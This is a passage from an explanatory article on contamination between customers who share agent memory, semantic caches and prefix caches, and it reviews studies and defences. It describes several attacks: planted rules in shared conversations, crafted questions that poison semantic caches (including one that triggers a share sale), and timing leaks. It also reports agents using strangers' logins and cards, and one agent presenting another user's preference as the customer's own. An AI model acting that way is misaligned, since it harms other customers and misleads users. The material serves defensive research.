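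In another of the paper's cases, the system kept all twelve protected values from a worksheet out of memory, while two general lessons from the same task reached other users. Its designers intended this, but the system could also classify the 14-day rule as a general lesson and share it.

### Errors that every reader is allowed to see

Isolation also does not prevent false content within one tenant. If the shoe retailer extends its refund period from 14 to 30 days, the old note will keep misleading the retailer's own customers, however well the database separates the companies. Cockroach Labs acknowledges that row-level security does not prevent poisoning by malicious instructions in a tenant's own records either.

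Correcting the old note can also be difficult. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* found that MemClaw rejected new memories that closely resembled old ones before it checked for contradictions. "Refunds close after 30 days" is worded almost the same as "refunds close after 14 days", so the service could reject the correction as a duplicate. It rejected 206 of 400 memories in the test, though repetitive test sentences caused some of these rejections. In the 90 cases where it accepted both contradictory statements, it always marked the older one as outdated.

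AWS also recommends signing sensitive memories so that the system can detect tampering. A signature would confirm that nobody had altered the refund note since the agent wrote it, but it wouldn't show that the rule was out of date or had only applied to one retailer.

Some stores are shared by all tenants by design. AWS advises operators to keep memory separate by default and grant exceptions explicitly, but it accepts deliberate sharing, such as a product knowledge base that every support agent reads. If the 14-day rule gets into such a knowledge base, all 40 companies' agents have permission to read it, so an access check that works correctly won't stop them.

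## Rules that are right for one customer and wrong for the next

An agent can have permission to read a note and still apply it to a customer for whom it is false. Yang and colleagues call this problem unintentional cross-user contamination, and in *No Attacker Needed*, the April 2026 study behind the "last year" example, they measured how often it happens when every user acts in good faith. The first user's exchange is harmless and correct in its own setting, but the agent reuses something from it outside that setting for another user, who gets a worse result. Harmless reuse doesn't count, since useful reuse is the reason for having a shared store.

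As described earlier, they ran each later request with and without the first user's exchange in the store. In the notation introduced with the "last year" example, they compared

f(u′, x′, R(S, u′, x′)) with f(u′, x′, R(S⁺, u′, x′))

where S⁺ is the store S plus whatever the agent saved from that exchange. They kept only later requests that the agent handled correctly with S, so the saved exchange is the likely cause of any error with S⁺.

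### What the later user inherits

The researchers sorted the inherited rules by what they change. A rule about meaning changes how the agent interprets a request. For example, one hospital user asked for the five most frequent lab tests and said that microbiology cultures count as lab tests for a clinical dashboard. A later user asked the same question without that instruction, but the agent still counted cultures and included them in the list.

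A data transformation rule changes how the agent processes or presents a result. One user wanted the number of a patient's hospital visits reported only as "zero" or "nonzero". Another user then asked about a patient with one visit and got "nonzero" instead of 1.

A procedural rule changes the steps the agent follows. For a review of hospital usage, one user ranked medical procedures by the number of different patients who had each one. A later user wanted the ordinary ranking, by how many times each procedure was performed, but got the ranking by patients.

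The 14-day refund rule is a company's policy rather than a way of working, so it doesn't fit any of these types exactly, but it also goes wrong because it is missing a condition.

### How often it happened

Yang and colleagues wrote 34 such rules by hand. They tested 25 of them on an agent that writes code to answer questions about hospital records. The records came from two public collections of intensive-care data, MIMIC-III (11 rules) and eICU (14 rules). The researchers tested the other nine on an assistant in a simulated workspace on Slack, a messaging service for companies. They paired each rule with up to three related later tasks and ran each pair three times. All the agents used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024.

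The saved exchange contaminated 59.6% of the later runs on MIMIC-III, 70.7% on eICU and 57.4% on Slack. The two hospital figures are more reliable because the researchers could compare each answer with a known correct one. On Slack, GPT-4o judged whether the assistant's behaviour reflected the earlier rule. Not every such case was a serious error; in one, the assistant only added an unwanted "Action item" line to a summary.

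The setup also made it very likely that the agent would read the rule. The hospital agent's memory held four ordinary entries and the saved exchange, and the agent retrieved four of these five for each question. The later questions were written to resemble the earlier ones. On Slack, the assistant read the whole shared conversation without needing to search. The rates therefore measure what an agent does with another user's rule after reading it, not how often it would come across one.

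### Cleaning the words but not the code

The researchers then tried to remove local rules before storage, using a method they call Sanitized Shared Interaction. A language model rewrote each exchange, keeping the general question and the facts but deleting additions such as a request to round costs for a report. If it could not separate the additions from the rest, it stored nothing.

Contaminated runs before and after cleaning, in %:

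| | Meaning | Transformation | Procedure | All rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59 → 28 | 69 → 47 | 44 → 41 | 60 → 41 |
| eICU | 89 → 63 | 67 → 7 | 64 → 50 | 71 → 33 |
| Slack | 83 → 0 | 20 → 7 | 67 → 7 | 57 → 6 |

Cleaning worked well on Slack because the rules existed only as text in the conversation. The hospital agent's memory also held the code used to answer each question, and cleaning left that code's logic in place.

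For example, one user asked how a patient's respiration reading had changed and wanted only the size of the change. The agent's code subtracted the lowest reading from the highest. Cleaning deleted the request for only the size from the stored question, which made the entry look general, but left the code unchanged. When a later user asked the question without that request, the agent reused the code and answered 26. The correct answer, the last reading minus the first, was −1. The code was a poor answer even to the first user's question, since the size of a change of −1 is 1.

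Cleaning seems to have removed less contamination when the agent copied old code more often. Both hospital collections had similar rules about rounding and dates, yet cleaning reduced contamination from transformation rules to 7% on eICU and only to 47% on MIMIC-III. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its questions require at least three joins between them. Yang and colleagues suggest that the agent copied more on MIMIC-III because writing a new query was harder.

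Rules about procedure changed least on both hospital collections. The researchers suggest that this is because a rounding rule is a single function call, which a better filter could find and delete, whereas a procedure shapes the whole program. That explanation doesn't fit all of their examples, because counting each patient once takes only a single keyword in the query.

A support agent could have the same problem if it saved a small program for calculating refund deadlines that contained the number 14. Even if a filter removed every mention of the shoe retailer's policy from the accompanying text, the program would still turn away the furniture company's customers.

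The hospital agent's failures were either missing answers, which users notice, or wrong answers, which can easily go undetected. On eICU, wrong answers made up 98% of failures before cleaning and 84% after. Missing answers made up a larger share on MIMIC-III, 41% both before and after cleaning, because altered code more often failed to run on its more complicated tables.

### Agents that confuse their users

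The Slack workspace came from *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study of deliberate poisoning. *MURMUR* simulated agents that serve several people in one shared conversation. An attacker joins the conversation and posts what looks like an ordinary rule, such as one requiring all reminders to include a certain link. The attack succeeds if the agent follows the rule while serving someone else.

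When each session contained one attack and one ordinary task, the attack succeeded 69.4% of the time with GPT-4.1 and 84.9% with Claude Sonnet 4. A filter for malicious instructions reduced these rates to 43.3% and 56.3%. Instructions hidden in documents and other tool results, which model developers have worked hard to defend against, succeeded at most 3.8% of the time. In sessions with five tasks, an attack that affected at least one task usually affected four or five.

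Patlan and colleagues think the cause is how models learn to handle conversations. A model distinguishes the operator's instructions, the user's messages and its own replies, but it doesn't reliably distinguish one user from another. It can learn to distrust a command in a document, but a request from a member of the group looks legitimate. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers inferred it from their results and did not test it separately. It would also explain accidental contamination, since an agent that loses track of who made a request can't tell which users it should apply to.

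As a defence, they sorted users into groups by task and let the agent read only the current group's messages. None of the attacks in their test succeeded with this defence in place. However, the share of Slack tasks that GPT-4.1 completed fell from 81.3% to 66.7%, which the researchers attribute to sorting errors that kept necessary messages from the agent. Members of the same group could still affect each other. Sorting by company should be more reliable than sorting by task, because a support platform already knows which company each request belongs to.

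### From colleagues to companies

In both studies, the users share one agent and have reasons to share its memory or conversation. Separate companies usually have no such reason, and a database that keeps their records apart prevents this kind of contamination between them. If companies do share a store, contamination can spread between them in the same way.

These percentages don't apply to a real platform, because Yang and colleagues designed their 34 rules to cause errors when reused, and a real store would hold many other notes that a search could return instead of any one rule. GPT-4o is also several generations old. But companies probably differ from each other more than colleagues do, which makes a rule learned from one company more likely to be wrong for another. Two analysts at one hospital will mostly agree on what a lab test is, while 40 retailers can have 40 refund policies. A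 platform's operator can measure its own error rate by running the same paired test on its own store.

The results apply most directly within a single tenant, for example if the furniture company's sales and accounting teams share one agent but define "last year" differently.

### What one customer can learn from another

Keeping every user's memory separate limits each agent to learning from its own user. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You*, Hu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) estimated how much agents lose from this limit, using a system called ShareMem that pools procedures but keeps preferences private. A shared entry might describe how to book a flight and list the seat class as something to check. The agent then looks up the preferred class in the current user's memory.

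The researchers used four models to compare ShareMem with agents that had only their own user's procedures and preferences. Sharing raised the proportion of correct steps in a web-browsing test by 2.4 to 4.1 percentage points. It raised average success on service tasks, such as deliveries and travel bookings, by about 1.3 to 2.5 points, and a coding score out of 100 by 0.2 to 2.9. The gains were modest but appeared with every model.

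Sharing helped less when the user's own agent already knew more. In the web test with the model Qwen, sharing added 4.1 points when users had no experience of their own with the website, 1.3 points when they had experience with it for about half of the tasks, and nothing when they had it for nearly all of them. A platform's newest customers would therefore benefit most, but the agent also knows least about their local rules.

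The benefit of sharing also depended on how reliable the experience was. When the researchers replaced correct demonstrations with recordings of an agent's own attempts, including unsuccessful ones, step success fell by 5.9 points with sharing and by 1.5 points without it. Sharing then had almost no advantage, with 40.7% step success against 40.4% without it. The comparison isn't quite even, because the agents without sharing had only experience from other websites and so had less to lose from bad examples.

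*Who Remembers What?* reports larger gains on coding and spreadsheet tasks. Its system keeps separate memories for each user, each agent, and each pair of user and agent, plus one shared by everybody. Agents using it solved about 13 to 16 percentage points more tasks than agents without memory, while memory private to each pair added only 4.3 points. When the researchers gave agents the wrong user's memories, the agents still solved as many tasks but followed only 21–33% of the current user's preferences for how to write documents.

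A company's policy, such as the shoe retailer's 14-day rule, applies to all of that company's shoppers and to nobody else's, so it is neither a general lesson nor a personal preference. The system in *Who Remembers What?* has no level for a group such as a company, a limitation the paper acknowledges. The system would have to file the rule under one shopper, so the retailer's other shoppers would miss it, or under everybody, so it would also reach other companies' customers.

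Pooling can help identify such rules. *SkillClaw* (2026), which describes a system for building shared skills from many users' sessions, argues that one user rarely provides enough evidence to distinguish a general improvement from a fix for an unusual case. A platform that compared refund cases from 40 companies would soon find that 14 days was one company's limit, if each case still carried the company's name.

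Good advice can fail in a new setting. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) examined coding tasks that agents solved without borrowed memories but failed with them. Some memories resembled the task only superficially, and others encouraged the agent to rely on weak checks of its own work. Agents also applied sound practices to tasks that needed a different approach.

Some benefits of sharing don't require memories to cross between customers. Lum and Zhang (2026), in *Kernel-Managed Shared Memory for System-Wide Personalization*, shared memories only among agents serving the same user. With GPT-4o, the assistant scored 4.69 out of 5 for using the user's profile, compared with 1.05 without sharing. The baseline was easy to beat, because without sharing the assistant knew almost nothing about the user. A platform could still share memories this way among one company's agents without exposing them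 to another company.

### Naming the owner

Hu and colleagues tested owner labels as a safeguard for shared memory, using a version of their system, ShareMem, in which agents could also read other users' preferences. Each preference was labeled with its owner, and the prompt told agents that the current user's preferences took priority. In the service and coding tests, this version had lower average scores than the standard ShareMem with every model.

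Some agents also followed the wrong person's preferences. The researchers audited failed tasks in which the agent had seen other users' preferences, and confirmed misuse in 235 of 6,809 service tasks and 166 of 4,904 coding tasks, or about 3.4% of each. For the model Gemma, the rate on coding tasks was 10.7%. In one service task, a customer who liked extra ice asked for a milk tea. The agent ordered it hot, as another user had once done, and said this was the customer's own past preference. The audit relied on a language model and counted only cases that the model confirmed three times, so it may have missed some.

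Hu and colleagues don't establish why the labels failed. In the service examples they describe, the request left a choice open, and the agent filled the gap with someone else's preference. An open choice can't explain the coding examples, in which the user had a naming rule and the agent adopted another user's rule instead. Both kinds of error would make sense if models are as poor at telling users apart as Patlan and colleagues believe. Search can add to the problem. The system retrieved ten preferences and normally reserved seven of those places for the current user's. Without that reservation, fewer than two of the ten belonged to the current user on average.

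*Whose Credential Is It?* (Liu et al., 2026) suggests that the way stored logins are labelled affects whether an agent uses the wrong person's account. The study used AppWorld, a simulation in which 99 people have accounts for services such as shopping, email and payments. The researchers put all 763 past logins into one store. For 84.7% of the apps that a task required, the search returned somebody else's login. That is already leakage, but the agents rarely used those logins. DeepSeek's model used another person's account in none of 60 runs when the notes described earlier sessions, and in three of 60 when they presented the logins as facts about the current user.

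In a deliberately risky test, the researchers then replaced the user's login for one app with another person's, under a heading that described the logins as records from the user's previous sessions. Seven models, including GPT-6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, used the wrong login in 80–94% of runs and changed the other person's account in up to 43%. In one run, the agent bought earbuds with a stranger's saved card and passed the official check for task completion. Misuse almost disappeared when the user's own login was also in memory.

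Naming the owner inside the note was nearly as effective. When notes that began "Earlier session" were changed to begin "Earlier session for Norman Smith", for example, misuse fell from 92 to 1 of 305 paired runs. A tag with the owner's name at the end of a line was less dependable. It reduced misuse from 28 to 0 of 35 runs for Grok 4.7 but only from 31 to 28 for Claude Sonnet 5. With a general instruction to use only the current user's logins, Sonnet still misused logins in 25 runs. Even when every login was correct, three models completed three to five fewer of 35 tasks with the named notes than with no memory.

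This seems to conflict with *Manufactured Confidence*, in which agents paid little attention to where a memory came from and ignored a label marking it as doubtful. The results may be compatible, because an agent can compare an owner's name with the name of the user it is serving, but a warning that a memory is doubtful gives it nothing to compare. If so, "The shoe retailer's refunds close after 14 days" should be much safer than the original note, because the furniture company's agent can see that the names don't match. However, So and colleagues tested passwords in one simulation, and an agent may be more willing to use another customer's policy than another customer's password.

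The name also has to be correct. When the researchers labelled the other person's login with the current user's name, DeepSeek used the login in 13 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 19. With the false name at the start of the line, they used it in 32 and 30 runs. For this reason, So and colleagues recommend identifying the owner from the authenticated session, in which the system has verified who the user is, and keeping separate stores as the main protection. Lum and Zhang had a similar problem while developing their system, when they mixed up different users' memories by using an agent's identifier instead of the user's.

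*Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, proposes that writing an item to a shared store may keep or narrow its scope but never silently widen it. Under that rule, the agent would save the 14-day limit for the shoe retailer alone, and applying it to the other 39 companies would require a separate, explicit decision.

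## Caches that return one customer's result to another

An owner's name in a stored note protects customers only if an agent reads it before answering. A semantic cache returns its stored answer without running the model, so no agent can notice that the answer belongs to another company. The caching program has to find the right match itself, often using only the question.

Suppose the support platform puts one semantic cache in front of its agent. A shopper on the shoe retailer's website asks, "Can I still get a refund? I bought this 20 days ago." The program compares the question's embedding with those of earlier questions. None is close, so the agent looks up the retailer's policy and replies, "No, refunds close after 14 days." The program stores this reply with the question's embedding. An hour later, a shopper on the furniture company's website asks, "I bought this 20 days ago. Can I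 still get a refund?" The two questions differ only in the order of their sentences, so their similarity would almost certainly reach the threshold, and the furniture shopper would get the retailer's reply. A hit takes only milliseconds, according to AWS's *Solution architecture*, which describes a cache of this kind for agents.

Raising the threshold would not fix this. A threshold can separate questions that mean different things, but these two shoppers are asking the same question and need different answers because they bought from different companies. Neither names the company because each is already on the company's website. If they typed exactly the same words, the similarity would be 1 and the questions would match at any threshold.

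The program could compare the operator's instructions as well as the question. Microsoft's *llm-semantic-cache-lookup policy*, the documentation for a cache in its Azure cloud, describes a setting that removes those instructions from the comparison. The setting is off by default, so a company's name in the instructions would affect the similarity score. But if the 40 companies' instructions are otherwise the same, one different name among several hundred shared words may not lower the score enough to prevent a match.

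### How often ordinary questions get the wrong answer

AWS's *Impact and benchmarks* describes a large test without an attacker. AWS sent 63,796 chatbot questions, including paraphrased versions, to a cache that started empty. AWS News' summary of the results, *Lower cost and latency for AI using Amazon ElastiCache* (2025), reports that 91% of the cached answers were right at a threshold of 0.75, so about one in eleven was wrong.

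The questions came from Chatbot Arena, a public site for trying out chatbots, and covered general tasks such as writing and analysis. The test could detect when a cache confused two different questions, but it did not include companies that answer the same question differently. A support platform with a pooled cache would make both kinds of error, so 9% is probably too low an estimate for questions about policies.

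Unrelated questions seem to cause few false hits. *LaCache* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 500 random pairs of questions with 500 pairs of paraphrases and found a clear gap in similarity between the two groups. The errors come mostly from questions that look alike but need different answers, so a platform's error rate will depend on how many such questions its customers ask.

Some caches set a separate threshold for each stored question instead of using a single one. *Semantic Caching for LLM Applications*, an engineering guide, reports that one such system, vCache, has an error rate 26 times lower than that of caches with a fixed threshold. Such a system can learn that a question has many near-copies that need different answers, but it still can't distinguish between two shoppers who type the same words.

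### The fewest hits that can be wrong

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Similarity to Vulnerability*, prove a simple lower bound on the share of wrong hits. For one stored answer,

P(wrong | hit) ≥ 1 − P(right) / P(hit)

P(hit) is the share of incoming questions that match the stored one. P(right) is the share for which the stored answer would be correct, whether or not they match. The proof is that correct hits can't outnumber the questions for which the stored answer is correct, so any hits beyond that number must be wrong.

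For example, suppose that 60 of 100 questions hit the cache and that the stored answer is right for only 50 of the 100. At most 50 of the hits can be correct, so at least 10 of the 60, or about 17%, are wrong. The formula gives the same result, 1 − 0.50/0.60. The true number may be higher, because some of the 50 questions for which the stored answer is right may be among the 40 that missed the cache.

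The bound gives the operator no information if the answer is right for at least as many questions as hit the cache. With 40 hits instead of 60, the formula gives 1 − 0.50/0.40 = −0.25, which rules nothing out because a share can't be negative. Anywhere from none to all of the 40 hits could be wrong.

On the support platform, the bound is much more informative. If 100 refund questions come evenly from the 40 companies, the retailer's 14-day answer is right for an average of 2.5 of them. If the cache returns that answer to 60 of the questions, an average of at least 57.5 of them, or about 96%, get another company's rule.

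A lower threshold produces more hits but doesn't make the stored answer right for any more questions. Zhang and colleagues take this as support for their claim that semantic caches must trade security for efficiency. The bound is weak support, because the proof only counts questions and doesn't involve embeddings, so it would apply equally to a cache that matched questions at random. Their experiments are better evidence that an attacker can exploit the matching.

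### Planting an answer for somebody else's question

Many programs look up stored items by a hash, a short fingerprint of the text. With a good hash, changing one letter gives a completely different fingerprint, so an attacker can't get gradually closer to a chosen fingerprint. A semantic cache instead compares embeddings, and it is useful only if similar questions get similar embeddings. Zhang and colleagues argue that this lets an attacker search for text that has a different meaning from somebody else's question but a similar embedding.

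In CacheAttack, the attacker is an ordinary user who can't edit the cache directly. The attacker sends a crafted question, the model answers it, and the program stores the answer. When another user later asks an ordinary question, its embedding matches that of the crafted question, so the program returns the stored answer.

The researchers tested this with 50 ordinary questions from a public collection. With GPTCache, an open-source semantic cache, 83–87% of the questions hit the planted entry, depending on the attack version. In 77–81% of cases, the answer also contained what the attacker wanted. The hit rates were 78–81% on AWS and 87–88% on Azure. Without the attack, none of the questions hit a planted entry. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points between services mean little.

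The attack also worked fairly well when the attacker did not know which embedding model the cache used. Questions crafted with a different embedding model had a hit rate between 50% and 87%, depending on how similar the two models were. Changing the model that wrote the answers made almost no difference, because a cache hit does not run that model.

Liang and colleagues later reproduced the attack with 500 questions, ten times as many as the original test. About 95% of the crafted questions produced the answer the attacker wanted, and 79–80% of these then matched the victim's question. This larger test by a second team makes the original result considerably more convincing.

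The attack works only if the attacker and the victim share a cache, which depends on how the developer sets it up. These rates therefore don't mean that most customers of AWS or Azure are exposed. For AWS, Zhang and colleagues cite *Build a read-through semantic cache with Amazon OpenSearch Serverless and Amazon Bedrock*, AWS's guide to assembling a cache from AWS components, so their result applies to that design and not to every cache that runs on AWS.

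A false match can do more damage when the stored answer includes an action. Zhang and colleagues built a trading agent that could place orders and used GPTCache to store its responses. The attacker planted an entry whose response included an order to sell 5,000 shares of a stock. When a victim asked for investment advice based on recent market news, the question matched the planted entry and the agent sold shares from the victim's account. Without the attack, the agent gave cautious advice and made no trades. This is a single demonstration, but the same thing could plausibly happen on a support platform whose cache stores refund instructions with its replies.

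The researchers also tested agents that cache the results of tool calls, and 90.6% of attempts hit the intended entry. Their other scores are hard to interpret because the text and the table don't agree. According to the text, the scores under attack measure how often the agent used the attacker's tool and returned the attacker's result, so a successful attack should give high scores. In the table, however, the score for the choice of tool falls from 93.2% without an attack to 8.7% under attack, the score for the answer falls from 87.0% to 3.2%, and both drops are counted as success. These numbers make sense only if they measure how often the agent still used the correct tool and gave the correct answer. If so, the attack nearly always disrupted the agent, but the scores don't show how often the agent did what the attacker wanted.

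### Checks that try to catch a false match

Zhang and colleagues first tried adding a secret to the key by having the program add the same random string to every question before computing its embedding. An attacker who prepares a question on another computer then works with slightly different text. This lowered the hit rate by at most 21 percentage points, which would still leave most attacks working. If two questions have similar embeddings, adding the same string to both usually keeps their embeddings similar.

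Another defence screens out odd text. Crafted questions often contain unnatural wording, and a small language model can measure how improbable a text is before the program stores it. Zhang and colleagues suggested this check, and Liang and colleagues measured how well it works. They also tested a version that examines the question and answer together, a language model that judges each question, and their own defence, LaCache. Besides CacheAttack, they ran three attacks whose planted text contains the victim's question in full. The first two columns of results show how often planted answers reached the victim, and the last shows how often paraphrased questions still got a cached answer:

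| Defence | CacheAttack | Three other attacks | Paraphrases served |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 91–97% | 100% |
| Screening the question | 65% | 87–97% | 95% |
| Screening question and answer | 52% | 41–72% | 95% |
| Language model as judge | 1% | 44–87% | 99% |
| LaCache | 0% | 1–14% | 93% |

Screening did poorly because the attackers had also optimised their text to read naturally. The judge easily detected CacheAttack because its crafted questions combine unrelated subjects, but it often missed attacks that repeated the victim's own question.

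LaCache checks the answer as well as the question. If a new question x matches a stored question x′, the model generates the first 20 tokens of a new answer, and the program compares them with the first 20 tokens of the stored one. It returns the stored answer only if

sim(x, x′) ≥ τ₁ and sim(f₂₀(x), f₂₀(x′)) ≥ τ₂

where sim is the similarity of two texts' embeddings, f₂₀ is the opening of the answer, and τ₁ and τ₂ are the two thresholds. Otherwise, the model finishes the new answer. Liang and colleagues reason that an attacker has full control over the crafted question but much less over the answer, which has to be harmful and yet begin like the genuine one. They prove that LaCache will very probably detect an attack if the two answers differ clearly in meaning and the difference already shows in the opening. Even when attackers designed their questions to get past LaCache, only 4 of 200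 succeeded in one kind of attack and none in another.

An attack is more likely to succeed if the harmful text comes later in the answer. When the crafted question asked for a normal answer followed by the harmful text, 17% of attempts succeeded. The victim usually saw the correct answer first, and the harmful text often contradicted it. That contradiction might warn a careful reader, but not a program that acts on the response.

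The extra check takes about 69 milliseconds per question if a small model writes the 20 tokens. Liang and colleagues estimate that LaCache saves 73–97% as much computation as an ordinary semantic cache.

However, LaCache may do little for the refund question. "Refunds close after 14 days" and "Refunds close after 30 days" differ by one number, and their embeddings may be close enough to pass the check. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that subtle misinformation falls outside their guarantee, but expect it to be of little value to attackers. That is reasonable for attacks, but accidental errors can happen even when nobody benefits from them. Also, if the small model's prompt doesn't include the furniture company's policy, the model can't write the correct opening to compare with the stored one.

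### One cache for each company

A more reliable solution is to store the customer's identity with each answer and search only that customer's entries. Zhang and colleagues write this rule for user u as

hit(k, u) if some entry i has uᵢ = u and sim(k, kᵢ) ≥ τ

where k is the new question's embedding, uᵢ and kᵢ are the user and the embedding stored with entry i, and τ is the threshold. An attacker's entry then stays in the attacker's own part of the cache, however similar the questions are. Redis, a database company whose software many operators use for caching, recommends the same combination of a flexible similarity test with hard boundaries such as the tenant.

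Both AWS and Azure support this, but leave it to the developer. AWS's *Multi-turn conversation caching* shows how to attach a user's identifier to each entry and filter by it before searching for the nearest question. It also recommends a global cache with no filter for FAQ bots and common queries. A refund question is a common query, so a developer who followed this advice on the support platform could pool all 40 companies' answers. AWS's *Best practices* recommends filters based on details such as product or region, and advises against caching answers that change often.

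On Azure, the developer can divide the cache into separate parts by adding a "vary-by" element. Microsoft's example divides it by the caller's subscription identifier, which would separate the 40 companies if each had its own subscription. If the platform sent all their questions through one subscription, it would need to use its own identifier for each company instead. The example also keeps answers for only 60 seconds, which limits how many shoppers a wrong answer can reach.

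Zhang and colleagues warn that separate caches get fewer hits and store many near-identical answers, but they don't measure the loss in efficiency. A rough calculation suggests that the loss depends on how common the questions are. Suppose that shoppers ask one refund question 1,000 times, 25 times at each of 40 companies, and that no answer expires. A pooled cache would generate one answer and reuse it 999 times. Separate caches would generate 40 answers and reuse them 960 times. For common questions, separation therefore reduces reuse only slightly, and it avoids giving 975 shoppers an answer generated for another company. If each company got a question only once, separate caches would never reuse an answer to it. Short expiry times would also make separate caches less efficient relative to a pooled one, because each company's answer would more often expire before its next shopper asked.

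Giving each shopper a separate cache would be even safer, but it would lose most of the savings, since few shoppers ask the same question twice. One cache per company is a sensible compromise for answers that depend only on company policy. It doesn't stop one of the furniture company's shoppers from attacking another, so the operator may also want a check such as LaCache inside each cache. Answers about a particular person's order should not go into a shared cache.

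### Why a prefix cache usually leaves answers unchanged

A prefix cache reuses the model's intermediate numbers only where two prompts open identically. *Governing the KV Cache* writes the chain of block labels that ensures this as

h₀ = H(tokens of block 0), and hⱼ = H(hⱼ₋₁, tokens of block j)

where H is a hash function and hⱼ the label of block j. vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching*, the documentation of a widely used program for running language models, gives an example with blocks of four tokens. A new prompt of 14 tokens agrees with an earlier one on the first 10. The program reuses two full blocks, or eight tokens, and computes the rest again because the third block matches only in part.

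Reusing the numbers doesn't change the answer, because the model would have computed the same numbers from the same text. On the support platform, the prompts for both shoppers might begin with the same general instructions, so the program can reuse the numbers for that part. The prompts first differ where one contains the retailer's policy and the other contains the furniture company's. From that point on, the model computes the numbers separately for each shopper.

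This holds only if the label includes everything that affects the numbers. In Song and colleagues' study, accuracy fell because the label omitted which adapter the model was using. vLLM adds the adapter's identifier to the label. It also adds a hash of any image, because the prompt's tokens alone don't show which image the user sent.

It also holds only if the match is exact. To get more hits, some experimental caches reuse the intermediate numbers for prompts that are similar but not identical. When Zhang and colleagues attacked a cache of this kind, 80–86% of ordinary questions reused numbers from a planted prompt. Such a cache has much the same weakness as a semantic cache, even though it stores numbers instead of finished answers.

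### When two prompts get the same label

A hash can give two different texts the same label, which is called a collision. The program would then reuse numbers computed from the wrong text, and the model would continue as though the prompt had begun with that text. In principle, a false claim in an attacker's prompt could influence another customer's answer this way without appearing in that customer's prompt.

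vLLM had a flaw that made such collisions easier to arrange, which its developers disclosed in February 2025 as CVE-2025-25183. OSV's *GHSA-rm76-4mrf-v9r8* (2025), the advisory for the flaw, explains that vLLM relied on a hash function built into the programming language Python. From Python 3.12 on, one of the values that went into the labels became constant and predictable. An attacker who knew another customer's prompt could therefore look for a different prompt with the same label and send it first. The advisory rates the severity as low, at 2.6 out of 10.

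Version 0.7.2 fixed the flaw by starting the labels from a new, unpredictable value each time vLLM runs. Collisions were still possible but no longer easy to predict. By the advisory's estimate, a cache with room for 50,000 messages, with prompts averaging 300 in length, would have about one accidental collision per trillion requests. Accidental collisions are therefore a negligible source of contamination compared with false hits in a semantic cache.

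The advisory calls SHA-256, a hash function designed to resist deliberate collisions, the best solution, but says that it would be slower and use more memory. An earlier version of vLLM's *Automatic Prefix Caching* recommended SHA-256 for services with many tenants, though the built-in function was still the default. According to *Avoiding hash collisions in prefix cache*, a post on vLLM's forum, labeling 50,000 tokens took 3.64 milliseconds with SHA-256 and 0.83 with the built-in function, a small difference for a prompt the length of a short novel. SHA-256 became the default in version 0.11. vLLM still offers faster functions, with a warning that they could in theory cause incorrect cache reuse and leaks between tenants.

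### What the response time gives away

The more common risk with prefix caches is leakage. A model starts replying sooner when the cache already holds the opening of a prompt. On an Nvidia A100 data-centre chip, *Governing the KV Cache* measured 149.6 milliseconds to the first token of a reply when the prompt was new, and 32.8 milliseconds when the cache held the prompt's 2,119-token opening. If customers share the cache, an attacker can send a guess at another customer's prompt and time the reply. A fast reply suggests that somebody else recently sent the same text. The attack reveals true information and doesn't change the other customer's answers.

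An attacker who must guess a whole block of 16 tokens at once has practically no chance of guessing free text. But many business prompts follow a template in which only a name or account number varies. An attacker who knows the template can test with a single request whether the service recently handled a particular account, so larger blocks do little to protect such prompts.

The timing difference is sometimes too small to exploit. Pennas, Papaioannou and colleagues (2026) found in *CacheSolidarity* that the difference grows with the length of the shared opening and the size of the model. It almost disappears when the service is busy, because waiting in the queue then takes longer than the computation the cache saves.

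Semantic caches have the same problem, and an attacker doesn't need the exact words. *Governing the KV Cache* cites an attack that recovered 43% to 100% of the targeted content from semantic caches, depending on which area of law the questions were about.

### The price of keeping prefix caches apart

The simplest protection for a prefix cache is to add a secret value for each customer, called a salt, to the first block's label:

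h₀ = H(salt, tokens of block 0)

Every later label depends on the first, so customers with different salts can never share a block. Computing the salt takes about a millionth of a second. The salt works here, though the secret string did little for semantic caches, because a prefix cache compares labels for equality and different salts give different labels. *Governing the KV Cache* points out that no salt can reliably separate two similar embeddings, so a semantic cache needs a separate index for each customer.

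vLLM lets operators add a salt to each request, but doesn't separate customers by default. Among commercial providers, Pennas and colleagues report that Anthropic now also separates workspaces within an organisation, and that Azure separates subscriptions.

Fully separating customers' caches makes the model process shared instructions again for each customer. In *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2025) found that this lengthened the wait before a reply starts by 2–9% for a model with 13 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) and by 8–39% for one with 70 billion. The increase depends on how much users' prompts have in common. In three collections of prompts, the proportion of cached material that different users could share ranged from 9% to 63%.

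Chu and colleagues' own system, SafeKV, shares only the parts of prompts that seem to contain nothing private. It keeps every new block private until it has checked the contents. Simple rules flag items such as phone numbers, a small language model checks for what the rules miss, and the main model decides the difficult cases. SafeKV handled up to 2.66 times as many requests as full separation in the same time. In more than 94% of attempts on average, attackers couldn't reliably tell whether private text was in the cache.

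CacheSolidarity records who created each block and detects when a second user reuses it, rather than trying to recognise private text. It allows the first such reuse but marks the block. After that, other users can reuse the text up to the marked block, but not another user's text beyond it. For example, many customers can share the instructions at the start of a prompt, while the names and account numbers that follow stay separate. Compared with full separation between users, CacheSolidarity reused up to 70% more cached material and reduced delays by up to 30%.

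In Pennas and colleagues' comparison, CacheSolidarity protected 96.1% of prompts with private information and SafeKV protected 97.0%. SafeKV missed private details in unusual forms, such as an email address spelled out in words. CacheSolidarity fails if the secret is in the very first block or if the attacker's first guess is correct. Its speed advantage over SafeKV is less certain, because the researchers had to rebuild SafeKV from its description and, in most tests, its privacy checker had to share a chip with the main model. When the checker had its own chip, SafeKV's speed came much closer to CacheSolidarity's. Pennas and colleagues recommend full separation for anyone who needs complete protection.

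*Governing the KV Cache* proposes sharing the common instructions and adding the salt only where customers' prompts begin to differ. With 2,000 tokens of shared instructions and 119 private ones, the paper's estimate is that this would save about 93% as much time as full sharing. With 1,500 shared tokens, the estimate falls to 63%. Both figures are calculated from the timings on the A100, and the defence was tested only in simulation. Current serving programs also don't let operators choose where to add the salt.

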